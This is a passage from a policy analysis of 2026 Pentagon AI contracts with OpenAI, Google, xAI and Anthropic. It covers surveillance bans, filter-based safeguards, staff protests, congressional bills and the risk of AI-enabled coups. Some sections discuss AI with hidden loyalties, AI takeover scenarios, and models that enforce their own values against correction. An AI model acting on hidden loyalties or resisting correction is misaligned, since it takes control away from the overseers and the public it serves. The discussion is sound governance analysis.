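Tillipman objects to two phrases in the amendment, including "consistent with applicable laws," which could either reinforce the ban or limit it to what the law already forbids. She thinks the rest of the agreement favors the second reading, because OpenAI defined its limits by existing legal authorities, and the Pentagon interprets those authorities first. OpenAI and the Pentagon may agree today on what the Fourth Amendment requires, but the government could change its view. OpenAI could then dispute the new interpretation, probably months or years after the contested use.

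The sentence on purchased data is the best argument against her reading. Current law generally lets the government buy and analyze such data, so there would have been little reason to mention it if the amendment forbade only what was already illegal. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army whom thezvi quotes, agrees that the sentence goes beyond current law if the Pentagon applies it in good faith.

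Tillipman's objection to "intentionally" is harder to answer. She warns that the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition" unless the contract treats foreseeable results that include information about Americans as events that need their own controls. For example, an analyst might ask the model to map the contacts of a foreign arms dealer and get an answer that includes the names and movements of 40 Americans. The analyst was looking for the dealer's network, so the Pentagon could call the information about Americans incidental. The amendment does not define "domestic surveillance" or explain what the analyst must do with the 40 names.

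That danger is real, but a ban without the word "intentionally" would be hard to obey. Foreign intelligence regularly contains information about Americans, and an analyst can't know in advance everything a search will return. A rule on deleting or masking the names would address the problem better than dropping the word. The unpublished parts of the contract may contain such a rule.

### OpenAI's control over its filters

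OpenAI relies less on this wording than on its technology. It says the models run only in the cloud, behind a "safety stack" (its filters, classifiers and other safeguards) that it operates and updates, and that security-cleared employees are "in the loop". According to OpenAI, this arrangement lets it verify for itself that nobody crosses its red lines. It also says it has not given the Pentagon any models that lack safety training.

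On this basis OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. Thezvi disputed this in March, writing that Anthropic already had classifiers that could refuse requests and engineers who could monitor queries. Judge Lin found in August that Anthropic could neither see nor block the Pentagon's prompts, which supports OpenAI on this point. If OpenAI's description is accurate, its agreement has weaker wording but much stronger means of enforcement.

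The cloud requirement is a weaker safeguard against autonomous weapons than OpenAI suggests. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. But a model in a data center could select targets and send them to drones over a radio link. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought the distinction between running a model in the cloud and on the weapon made no difference, because such models would run in the cloud anyway. OpenAI's filters would have to recognize and stop targeting from the cloud.

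It is uncertain whether the companies may use these filters, because they might block something lawful and the contract allows all lawful purposes. Thezvi reports that some people close to the negotiations believe a company under such a clause could not deliberately build filters to refuse lawful requests. Tillipman thinks Defense Secretary Hegseth's January memo gives the Pentagon's answer, because she reads its call for models without usage limits as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms.

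Altman's remarks to his staff, which she quotes, suggest that OpenAI depends partly on the government's goodwill. He told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and hoped that the government would work with OpenAI because its models were good, "even if our safety stack annoys them". Goodwill protects OpenAI less than a contractual right to refuse would. The published text contains no such right, but the government blacked out the entire oversight section, which might include one.

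OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. Because OpenAI runs the service, it could in principle also cut off access immediately, which Anthropic could not do. But the June presidential memorandum on military AI bars a company from withdrawing a deployed model on its own, so it is doubtful that OpenAI could cut off access against the government's wishes.

### Google's reported terms

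Google signed its agreement on April 27, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). A Pentagon official confirmed the deal, and a Google spokesperson confirmed that the company had amended its existing contract and would provide API access, which lets the government's own software send requests to Google's models.

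The agreement itself is not public. Most of what outsiders know about its terms comes from The Information, which first reported the deal. A source separately confirmed the "all lawful use" clause to Axios for *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). As reported, the agreement has four important parts:

- the Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose";
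- autonomous weapons (which include choosing targets) and mass surveillance inside the United States are uses that the AI is "not intended for" and "should not" serve "without appropriate human oversight and control";
- Google gets no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making";
- Google will adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request.

Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, argued that "should not" is different from "shall not" and imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon, according to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. A Pentagon lawyer might still cite the sentence when advising a commander, and Google could quote it in a complaint, but Google would have trouble showing a breach.

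The sentence is loose even as a statement of intent, because "without appropriate human oversight and control" can apply to surveillance as well as to weapons. A Google spokesperson seemed to read it that way, saying AI should not be used for "surveillance or autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight", according to *Google's Gemini AI Cleared for Classified Pentagon Operations*. On that reading, mass surveillance of Americans would be consistent with the statement as long as officials supervised it properly.

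Google must adjust any of its filters that blocks a lawful request. This term settles, in the government's favor, a conflict that OpenAI's published text leaves open. Bullock said in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) that OpenAI's contract appeared to have no such term. He cautioned that OpenAI has published only a small part of its agreement and that other clauses may undermine the reassuring ones. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

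Google had apparently asked for more. *Google, DOW in Talks to Deploy Gemini AI in Classified Settings* (Host, 2026) reports that in mid-April the company was proposing language to keep its AI out of domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons without a human in the loop. Google had already accepted "all lawful uses" in the same proposal, so the two sides may have disagreed only about how firmly to word the exceptions.

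### The staff letter and Google's answer

More than 580 Google employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai just before the deal became public. The number of signatories later reached about a thousand. They argued that the only way to guarantee that Google would not be associated with serious harm was to "reject any classified workloads" (IBTimes UK, *'Incredibly Ashamed'*).

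This went much further than Anthropic's position, which was to keep doing classified work with two bans in place. The argument for refusing is that a company can't check what happens on a secret network. Anthropic's experience partly supports this, but OpenAI's arrangement suggests that a company can still see some of what happens if it runs the service itself. The letter would also have ruled out classified uses that few signatories are likely to oppose, such as defending military networks from hackers.

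Google did not announce the deal to its staff. In an internal newsletter that Monday, its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, wrote that Google supported "the consensus that has emerged in the field regarding lawful use of AI", but he did not mention an agreement. Google later told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. In public, the company said it was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Google did not explain in any of these statements why it had accepted a non-binding sentence.

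The most detailed inside account comes from Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned in June. In late February he collected about 250 signatures on a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to oppose a deal. He also wrote a 25-page proposal for binding limits, an internal review body and an annual report to AI staff. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, passed the proposal to two senior policy employees. Turner writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that they never gave him an assessment. He was a participant with a strong view, and he acknowledges there may have been a legitimate reason he did not know about.

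Hassabis defended the agreement by saying that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values prevail. He told staff that the company's AI principles had not changed. Google's test is still whether benefits substantially outweigh harms. Turner replies that Google can't weigh the harms of uses it never hears about.

Google does turn down some projects. The Next Web notes that on the day the classified deal became public, Bloomberg reported that Google had left the Pentagon's $100 million drone swarm competition, in which OpenAI's partners planned to use OpenAI's voice technology. Turner attributes Google's exit to an ethics review. Such a review can catch a project whose stated purpose is a weapon, but a general agreement does not require the Pentagon to state a purpose.

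The protests did not stop the deal, but they may have delayed it, because some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on a company that had abandoned Project Maven in 2018. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened the staff's position and that Google had since shut down many internal mailing lists, which made organizing harder.

Employees continued to object after the signing. In May, DeepMind workers in Britain began trying to form what would be the first union at a leading AI lab (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). A Google director left over the contracts in June (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). Dean left by early August, though no public information connects his departure to the deal. Two more DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned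 in October. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* reports that Kirsch doubted Google could monitor its models after delivery. The company replied that employees have channels for ethical concerns and that its policies forbid retaliation.

### xAI and the suppliers announced in May

xAI reached its agreement on classified systems in February, a few days before OpenAI, and reportedly accepted "all lawful use". Little else about its terms is public. Altman told his staff he assumed that xAI would in effect tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want", but that is a competitor's guess.

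On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with a larger group of companies. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. They would supply AI for "lawful operational use" on networks holding secret and more highly classified information. The deals were less complete than the announcement suggested. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), a spokesperson said that some companies were still finalizing the details, and Reflection had not yet released a model.

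Michael said the department had wanted "diversity of supply" after depending on one partner. More suppliers protect the military if one fails or withdraws, but they also give any company that wants to insist on a limit less leverage. Nvidia and Reflection work on open models, and if the Pentagon ran one itself, neither OpenAI's kind of monitoring nor Google's promise to adjust filters would apply.

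Several of the companies said nobody would use their technology for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said such uses would be illegal and urged the companies to trust its oversight, according to TechSpot. This is hard to accept for weapons because, as Senator Warren (2026) points out, no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons, and its directive sets out how to approve them.

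In her July 6 letter, Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements. She also asked whether the terms were identical, whether any company had received an offer that Anthropic had not, and whether OpenAI's wording had changed between February 28 and May 1. By then the Pentagon had told Congress little beyond the phrase "lawful operational use".

OpenAI has not announced another change to the contract since March. Its July principles for national security work, which also cover the contract, are commitments by OpenAI. The company can act on them through its filters, but they bind the Pentagon only if the contract includes them.

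### Searching purchased data on Americans

The wordings differ most clearly in a case that current law probably allows. Warren writes that the department regularly acquires large commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data. Carson gives the example of an officer who has phone location records and travel bookings from a data broker, and asks a model which people visited a certain mosque in Tulsa and then booked a trip to New York.

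Anthropic's ban would very probably forbid the search, because it examines everyone who visited the mosque rather than a particular suspect. The Pentagon could reply that searching one mosque's visitors is not "mass" surveillance, a term with no standard legal definition. Thezvi, relying partly on private sources, reports that the Pentagon offered other compromises late in the talks but insisted on analyzing large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans, and that Anthropic would not agree to this.

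OpenAI's February text would probably have allowed the search, since the Pentagon could argue that information sold openly is not "private". The March text appears to forbid it, but Carson describes how a determined government lawyer might get around the ban. In FISA, "surveillance" means roughly the interception of communications, so analyzing purchased records would not count. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest something that continues over time, and the officer runs only one search. If the dispute reached a court, the court would have good reason to reject this reading, because it would leave the words on purchased data with almost no purpose.

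Under Google's reported terms, the officer can run the search if it is lawful. The statement that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance does not prevent the search, and if a filter blocks it, the government can ask Google to change the filter. xAI's reported terms would also allow the search, unless an unpublished clause forbids it.

| Question | Ban Anthropic sought | OpenAI's March text | Google's reported terms |
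|---|---|---|---|
| Is the search allowed? | Probably not, even if lawful | Probably not, but the Pentagon could read the ban narrowly | Yes, if lawful |
| Who decides at the time? | The Pentagon, within a fixed ban | The Pentagon, unless OpenAI's filters refuse | The Pentagon |
| Who would know? | The Pentagon; Anthropic only if someone told it | The Pentagon, and OpenAI if its filters or staff notice | The Pentagon; Google probably not |
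| What could the company do? | Claim a breach or try to end the contract | Block the search, claim a breach or try to end the contract | Object, with no veto and no clear breach to claim |

OpenAI has the best chance of stopping the search before the officer gets an answer, if its filters work as it describes and the Pentagon accepts the refusal. The people in the records are not parties to any of these contracts and would probably never learn of the search, so they would depend on the company or someone inside the government to object.

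## Who should set the limits on government use

The limits in the Pentagon's AI contracts protect soldiers, civilians and people whose data the government buys, but none of these people took part in the negotiations. The elected government, the developers and Congress each have a claim to set those limits on their behalf.

### The elected government

When President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, he accused Anthropic of trying to make the Pentagon obey its "Terms of Service instead of our Constitution", as quoted in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Under Secretary Emil Michael also held that no supplier should be able to veto military operations.

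The best argument for letting the government set the limits is accountability. Suppose an AI company forbids the Navy to use its model in a blockade because the company's chief executive opposes the war. Voters can punish the president's party for the war, but they have no vote on the company's ban. Companies also answer to their customers rather than to the electorate. OpenAI rewrote its surveillance terms in March 2026 during a boycott of ChatGPT, and a boycott over a different issue could have led to terms most Americans would oppose.

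However, voters can hardly judge uses they never hear about. Hegseth introduced the "any lawful use" rule by memorandum, without a vote in Congress, and much of the work it covers is secret. Defenders of the government can answer that missiles and spy satellites are secret too, and that democracies supervise them through legislative committees, inspectors general and courts. They can also argue that a supplier's veto would only add another unelected decision-maker. This is a good argument against giving companies a say in operations, but it does not justify punishing a company that declines to sell on the government's terms.

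Most outside groups that filed briefs in Anthropic's appeal supported the company. The docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists 15 briefs for Anthropic filed on April 22, 2026, and one for the government, by Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute. Anthropic's supporters included former secretaries of the military services, former national security officials, 149 former judges, and Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary. Retired senior officers had joined the former service secretaries in an earlier filing. However, someone can consider the supply chain risk designation unlawful and still want the Pentagon to choose the terms on which it buys.

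TechNet, a network of technology executives, and three other trade associations made a narrower argument about procurement. They wrote that the Pentagon had turned a disagreement over commercial terms into a security finding that affects the whole industry. Their members were spending time and money working out whether they had to rebuild products that Claude had helped create. TechNet warned that companies will reconsider whether government work is worth the risk if an agency can skip the procedures Congress prescribed.

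Many of the associations' members sell to the government, so the associations had an interest in the outcome. The largest AI suppliers have not withdrawn. In May, two months after the designation, the Pentagon announced classified agreements with eight companies. The warning may apply better to a small software firm that cannot afford a long lawsuit. The D.C. Circuit later disagreed with the associations on procedure and found the Pentagon's notice to Anthropic lawful.

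### The developers

Dario Amodei based Anthropic's limits partly on its knowledge of how its models fail, and a developer has evidence that a single customer lacks. If a hospital and a shipping company both report that a model confuses places with similar names, the developer can warn the Army before the same error puts a village on a target list. But this knowledge justifies a limit only until the model passes suitable tests.

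FIRE (2026), a free speech organization, defended Anthropic on different grounds in a brief with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the libertarian Cato Institute and two other groups. They argued that people at Anthropic chose what Claude would say and refuse, so the First Amendment protects its safeguards as expression. On this view, the government may not force a company to change those choices, whether or not the company is wise or accountable, just as it may not tell a newspaper what to print.

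The free speech argument applies better to Claude's training than to the contractual ban on autonomous warfare, which did not change what Claude Gov wrote. A buyer can also normally refuse a product it dislikes, even if that product is a form of expression. FIRE responds that the Pentagon went well beyond refusing to buy and retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. The argument therefore supports protecting a company from punishment, but not entitling it to a contract.

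The biggest problem with letting developers set the limits is that they have dropped their own limits before. OpenAI and Google each decided on its own to drop a ban, and the public had no vote. Competition weakens such limits further, because the Pentagon can turn to a rival, as it did when Anthropic refused.

A temporary limit can still be useful if it gives Congress or another institution time to settle a question that the company cannot. Anthropic's refusal of a contract term made public a disagreement that might otherwise have stayed in emails and draft contracts, and a senator soon introduced a bill on the same two subjects.

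### Congress

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, said "Congress is behind in putting left and right limits on the use of AI" in a statement quoted in Newsmax's *Sen. Slotkin Introduces Bill Limiting Pentagon AI Use* (2026). Allison McManus took a similar view in the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published in October, and urged Congress to put the limits into the annual defense bill.

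A statute is public and applies to every supplier. A law on searches of purchased data would protect people equally whether an officer used ChatGPT or Gemini to search their data. The Pentagon could not change that law by amending a contract or rewriting a directive.

However, legislators may set weaker limits than a cautious company would, or fail to set any, and both happened in 2026. Supporters of legislation can reply that voters can find out who voted for a weak law and replace them. This accountability makes a weak law more legitimate than a secret contract, but it doesn't make anyone safer in the meantime.

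### The bills of 2026

Members of Congress proposed limits on military AI in separate bills and in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill.

| Proposal | Main provisions on AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Liccardo amendment | No federal retaliation against technology companies that limit uses of their products | Failed in March |
| Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act | No weapons that kill without human authorization, no AI in domestic mass surveillance or nuclear launch decisions | Introduced in March |
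| Gillibrand's bill | No AI in nuclear targeting | Introduced June 2 |
| Senate defense bill | Rules for human supervision of weapons, no AI in nuclear launch decisions | Approved by committee in June, then stalled |
| House defense bill | A program for reporting AI failures and vulnerabilities | Passed by the House on July 22 |

Congress does not appear to have enacted any of these proposals by early December.

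Slotkin's bill comes closest to the two bans Anthropic wanted to keep, and it would apply to every supplier. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, proposed an amendment to protect companies that set limits themselves, but Newsmax reports that it failed along party lines.

The Senate Armed Services Committee took a more permissive approach. It combined much of a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed with parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. According to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, Kelly wanted humans to keep authority over lethal force. But Liang notes that the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies. The Pentagon could therefore field a weapon that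 Anthropic's ban would rule out, as long as it met the requirements for testing, supervision and records.

The committee would also create a database of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The Pentagon's independent testing office would have to check that the weapons work against enemies who adapt, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Liang found the committee's text on domestic surveillance less specific than the other Democratic senators' proposals. Under the committee's text, an analyst searching purchased data might face few new restrictions.

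House legislators were concerned with speed as well as safety. Besides the reporting program, the version of the defense bill that the House Armed Services Committee approved included a framework for putting AI models on Pentagon platforms faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

The Senate bill stalled mainly over issues other than AI. A vote to begin debate failed on July 14, with 50 senators in favor and 46 against, because most such motions need 60 votes. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, cited military action involving Iran and the bill's cost, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In mid-November Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final version, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain.

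Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will take over the committees when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027. Any bill not passed by then lapses. Reed, whose text the Senate committee largely adopted, is in line to chair it (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026). His provisions could therefore easily return, though President Trump could still veto them.

The Pentagon has already set milestones for establishing a separate command for autonomous systems by October 2027, before Congress has authorized one. The Senate committee's bill would authorize the command, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported in early December that its support in Congress was in doubt.

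### The argument that state permissions concentrate power

A limit on government use also affects how power is distributed between the state and its citizens. The argument for concern has three steps:

1. The state gains uses of AI that companies deny to everyone else.
2. The developer cannot see what the state does with them.
3. AI replaces some of the soldiers and officials who could have refused an illegal order.

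If all three are true, a leader could turn the state's AI against political opponents, and few people would be able to notice or resist.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research group Forethought, is the most detailed account of where this could lead. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and identifies three dangers: AI workers that obey only an institution's leader, AI with loyalties hidden from its users, and a small group's exclusive access to the most capable systems. The plotters could be heads of state, military officials or the leaders of AI companies. The report covers much more than government contracts, but an exclusive permission combined with a model that rarely refuses could contribute to the first and third dangers.

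### Uses that only the state has

A permission reserved for governments is not alarming by itself, because states have always had powers that private parties lack. A navy may own cruise missiles, for example, and police with a warrant may tap a phone. Few people would feel safer if Anthropic extended its permission for offensive cyber operations to every customer.

AI can, however, remove a practical limit on a power the state already has. Suppose an agency may lawfully read certain messages and has 200 analysts who can each read 100 a day. It has to choose which 20,000 to read each day. With a model that reads 20 million a day, the agency no longer has to choose, even though the law has not changed. FIRE's brief cites recent research on using language models to identify anonymous internet users on a large scale, another task that once took too much labor to do to everyone.

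Competing suppliers and open-weight models reduce the state's advantage in software. A newspaper or an opposition party can buy a commercial model or run an open one to search government records or protect its own network. But it cannot use the model to obtain a wiretap or a fleet of armed drones. Competition also does little to restrain a government that buys from every supplier on the same terms. It helps more against another danger in the Forethought report, that an executive could secretly make one company's models loyal to himself, because he would not control the other companies' models.

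*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a 2026 reply to the Forethought report, identifies private companies as the more immediate risk. Anthropic alone chose which organizations could use Mythos's hacking ability to protect themselves. By the reply's account, Anthropic behaved responsibly, but it followed its own criteria, which no public rule required. Mythos also shows that the state does not always get the strongest tools first. The reply predicts that competitors, and eventually open models, will reach similar abilities. Wider access would end one company's sole control over these abilities, but it could also make it easier for small groups to disrupt important systems.

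### Uses that the developer cannot see

This claim is true of Claude Gov and probably of Google's classified models, but OpenAI says it monitors its own service. A developer's inability to see how its model is used also matters less than it seems if someone else oversees that use. A rifle maker does not see how soldiers use its rifles, but commanders, military courts and legislators can investigate a shooting. A developer that could read every classified prompt and block the ones it disliked would itself hold a great deal of power.

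Existing overseers have sometimes acted late, though. FIRE cites a 1974 newspaper report of a huge CIA operation against antiwar activists and other dissidents, and the Senate inquiry into intelligence abuses that reported in 1976. The law and the agencies' overseers did not prevent those operations. Overseers need records, and the Senate committee's bill would help them more than a developer's access would, because it requires target-selection records that an investigator could examine without giving a private company a view of the battlefield. The bill would not require records of an analyst's searches on an office computer.

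### Staff who could refuse

Of the three steps, replacing staff would change the most. Even a dictator needs people to run the state and put down uprisings, and those people can refuse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a dictator would no longer need them if obedient AI performed the state's key functions. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* makes the same point about armies, since robots may carry out orders that human soldiers would resist. Breaking up a protest by force might take 300 soldiers today, any of whom could refuse or call a reporter, but it might take only five operators with armed drones.

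The Pentagon's known uses of language models, such as filling out travel forms and analyzing intelligence, are far from this. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that the uncertainty of conflict tends to frustrate ambitious plans for military automation, and that armies adopting AI are likely to need more institutional procedures. Those procedures would involve more people who can object. The article predates the models in these contracts, so it is weak evidence about what AI can do now. War remains unpredictable even for a very capable model, but a leader would find it much easier to control unarmed citizens than to fight a war.

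Human refusal is not a dependable safeguard either. Soldiers have often obeyed illegal orders, and specialists disagree about when they should disobey civilian leaders. Parsons (2025) argues that a politically neutral military must disobey in some extraordinary circumstances, but Kori Schake and Jason Smith severely criticized this view. Still, a leader planning a coup must worry that some of the 300 soldiers will refuse, and that worry may deter the attempt.

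A model could also refuse some government requests, such as help with a coup, which is illegal and so not covered by "any lawful use". In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one reader suggested that developers should never train a version that follows every instruction, and one of the report's authors thought the idea plausible. But the model would have to recognize a coup. If two officials each claimed to be the lawful president, a model trained to refuse illegal orders would have to choose between them, and its developer's training would influence the choice. Another reader objected that a model that enforces its own values may be impossible to correct if those values turn out to be bad. American developers also have a commercial reason to be cautious about training models to refuse tasks, because the D.C. Circuit's ruling treats such training as a possible supply chain risk.

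### From concentration to a seizure of power

Even if all three steps are true, concentrated power does not have to end in a coup. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone predicting permanent disempowerment must explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail. In the United States, some of those ways still work. The governing party lost both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and Democrats have promised to oversee the Pentagon's contracts closely. A court also blocked the president's order against Anthropic.

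The Forethought report is about a future in which those checks might no longer be enough, because a leader with loyal automated forces could ignore a court or an election. The contracts signed so far do not create such forces, but they establish who may object when the government asks for more. That question would be easier to settle before an army depends on the systems.

Readers raised two objections to acting on the report. One was that leaders who fear a coup may appoint their own allies to supervise AI companies, which would concentrate power in the way they claim to be preventing. An author agreed that fear of the other side can make people want more power for themselves, and recommended broad alliances instead.

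The other objection compares a human coup with an AI takeover. Suppose an AI takeover would destroy nearly all the value of the future and a human coup only a tenth of it. If a successful coup ended the race to build AI and so prevented an AI takeover, the coup would be the lesser evil whenever the chance of an AI takeover would otherwise be above 10 percent. An author replied that because most people would oppose a coup, a plotter would have to trust AI to carry it out and could not easily use people to keep the AI under control. If the AI then handed power back to the plotter, it was probably well aligned, so the risk of an AI takeover had been small from the start. The calculation also leaves out the people who would have to live under the new ruler.

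*AI-enabled coups* recommends safeguards that no single leader can remove, including government oversight and technically enforced terms of service. Among the known Pentagon agreements, only OpenAI's comes close to having technically enforced terms, if its filters work as the company describes.
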